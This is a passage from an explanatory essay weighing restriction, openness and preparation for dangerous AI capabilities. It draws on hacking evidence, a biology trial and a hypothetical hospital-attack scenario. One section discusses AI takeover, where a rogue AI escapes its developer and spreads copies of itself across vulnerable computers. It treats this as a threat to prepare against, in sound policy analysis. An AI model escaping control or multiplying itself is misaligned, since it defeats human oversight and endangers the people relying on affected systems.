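The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on the loss of freedom. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that stopping proliferation would require controls on open-weight models and even on paid access to closed ones, which would leave the government deciding what software and research people could publish.

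The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The comparison with AGI has limits, because encryption mainly hides information, whereas a model can carry out an attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation is brittle, because if it is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could leave society unprotected. Resilience relies on many separate defences to reduce the damage, wherever the attack comes from. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every limit. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

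This plan's weakness is that it depends on thousands of organisations acting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on resilience is poor, partly because so many agencies and companies are hard to coordinate. Toner adds that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A government that is too slow to restrict a model may also fail to prepare for it in time.

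### Does AI help hackers or defenders more?

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software to see what breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defence. A company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can, and once it has fixed a flaw, nobody can exploit it in the new version.

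The best recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version.

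Projects maintained by volunteers fixed their flaws much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic thought its count had missed some unannounced fixes, and it expected many more fixes within the usual 90 days.

These are Anthropic's own figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds something "fishy" about the data, criticises the company for withholding details, and disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But there is other evidence that people are getting more reports than they can handle. CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that some programmes that pay for reports of flaws have shut down because of the backlog.

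A fix also protects people only after they install it. Verizon studied incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and found that the median time to fully fix a known flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the American government listed as already being used by attackers, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

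Attackers are faster. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix came out. This figure covers only flaws that somebody exploited, while the earlier figure covers known flaws in general, but both suggest that many defenders were already too slow before the most capable AI hacking tools arrived. Kutscher says that most successful break-ins in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures, so AI did not cause this problem.

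Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the target. It probably helps defenders most when one company writes a program and can update it automatically, as with a web browser. It helps attackers most against a hospital with old equipment and hardly any security staff. Software as a whole may well become safer once people have fixed the backlog of security flaws, but the hospital could be in more danger for years.

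### What about biology?

Biological defence is much slower than fixing software. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He therefore rejects the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Even if defenders download the same model on the same day as attackers, they still have to make the vaccine and get it to people.

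Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information is only one of the things an attacker needs. An attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can intervene at these steps without restricting AI, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

A randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, published in 2026, tested how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. In mid-2025, 153 novices attempted tasks similar to the steps for building a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the Internet, a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

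This is some evidence that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. It doesn't show how helpful the much stronger models of late 2026 would be, or what a trained biologist could do with them. A small increase in the number of capable attackers would matter more in biology than in most kinds of hacking, because one release could start a pandemic.

The case for restricting a model is therefore stronger when the danger is biological. The case for preparation is also strong, because measures such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment would help in a natural pandemic too. The letter's cybersecurity argument for giving defenders equal access is much weaker for biological threats.

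### Misuse, or an AI acting on its own?

Most of this evidence is about people who use AI to do harm, and Toner explicitly limits her argument to that danger. She has much less confidence that adaptation would work against an AI takeover because, she says, people have a lot of experience adapting to new weapons but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

An adaptation buffer helps partly because defenders can use a newer model against criminals who have an older one. If the newest model is itself the threat, defenders may have nothing stronger that they can trust. The trouble could also start in the first developer's data centre before any follower has caught up, when slowing the spread would come too late. For this kind of danger, how well the first developers contain their models and how fast the frontier advances matter more than how fast the technology spreads. Toner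 is therefore more hopeful about chip controls that limit who can build frontier models than about controls meant to keep older capabilities from terrorists.

Preparation would still help somewhat. A rogue AI would have fewer computers to run on if companies had fixed the flaws in their software and watched their AI chips closely, and even a modest reduction might stop its copies from multiplying. But an AGI might find new flaws faster than people could fix them. If a single failure could be irreversible, as in the worst cases of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, defences that work nine times out of ten would not be enough.

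Openness has a similar limitation. If many people had AGIs, some of the systems might help stop a rogue one. But if they were all copies of the same published model, they might share the same fault.

### How much is a delay worth?

People are exposed to a dangerous capability from when it becomes public until defences against it are ready. Suppose the capability will become public in five months and the defences will take twelve. People would then be exposed for seven months. Delaying publication by two months would cut the exposure to five months, and finishing the defences four months sooner would cut it to three. If nobody prepares, the defences will never be ready, and delaying publication will only postpone the harm.

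Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up in hacking. That lag is mostly not due to rules against publishing, and nobody knows how much longer such rules would make it. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation might gain a few months at most. Amodei expects more from chip controls, because he thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. If that's true, the controls may gain less time than he hopes.

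Judging a model by its general ability can also make the remaining time look shorter than it is. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on many tests, but British and American government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The cost of restriction to businesses depends on how many models it covers. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its programming costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A ban on all such models would take away savings like these. A rule that blocked only models that failed a safety test would cost businesses much less at first. But the skills that make a model good at programming also help it to hack, so the rule might eventually block many of the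 models that ordinary businesses want. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those whose developers have shown they can manage the risks. This would leave weaker models alone, though somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### A model that can shut down a hospital

Suppose that on 1 January a closed developer finds that its new model can break into a typical hospital's network and shut it down without human help. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a similar model will become available for anyone to download sometime between early May and early August. Nobody in this debate has published a plan for exactly this case, but the participants' positions suggest what they would do.

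| View | From January | When another developer is ready to publish | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Guard the weights, block distillation, negotiate tests with other countries | Test the model and block it if it fails | Try to limit hosting, and protect the next model better |
| Openness | Get capable models to as many defenders as possible | Let the developer publish | Let hospitals and security companies run the model themselves |
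| Preparation | Use the closed model to find flaws, fix hospital systems, practise recovery | Ask for a short delay if important fixes are unfinished | Keep fixing, and limit the damage from attacks |

Until May, these plans hardly conflict. People who want restriction can still want hospitals to be secure, and those who want openness can support special access for defenders in the meantime. A well-run hospital could do a great deal in four to seven months, which is roughly three to five times the median of 43 days for fixing a flaw. It could disconnect a scanner that no longer gets updates, and keep backups where an attacker can't reach them. Protecting backups is important because ransomware groups now deliberately attack them, according to Kutscher. But many hospitals would not be ready by August, judging by how few organisations had fixed even the flaws on the government's list.

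The main disagreement begins when another developer is ready to publish. If that developer were Z.ai, an American law could not stop it, though the Chinese government might. If the governments got a delay, it would help hospitals that were still making repairs but not those that had not started, which might feel less urgency if officials told them the model was under control.

If the developer published the model in May, a small hospital's security contractor could use it without asking anyone's permission. Criminals could use it too, probably sooner, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt new technology. Releasing the model to everyone at once therefore favours attackers for a while, which is a good argument for giving defenders access first.

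For this threat, a short delay with a list of repairs to finish seems better than immediate publication or a permanent ban. The delay would have a clear purpose, and officials could check hospitals' progress each month. Setting an end date would be much harder if the model could also escape from its developer and keep copies of itself running, because nobody knows what repairs would make such a model safe to publish.
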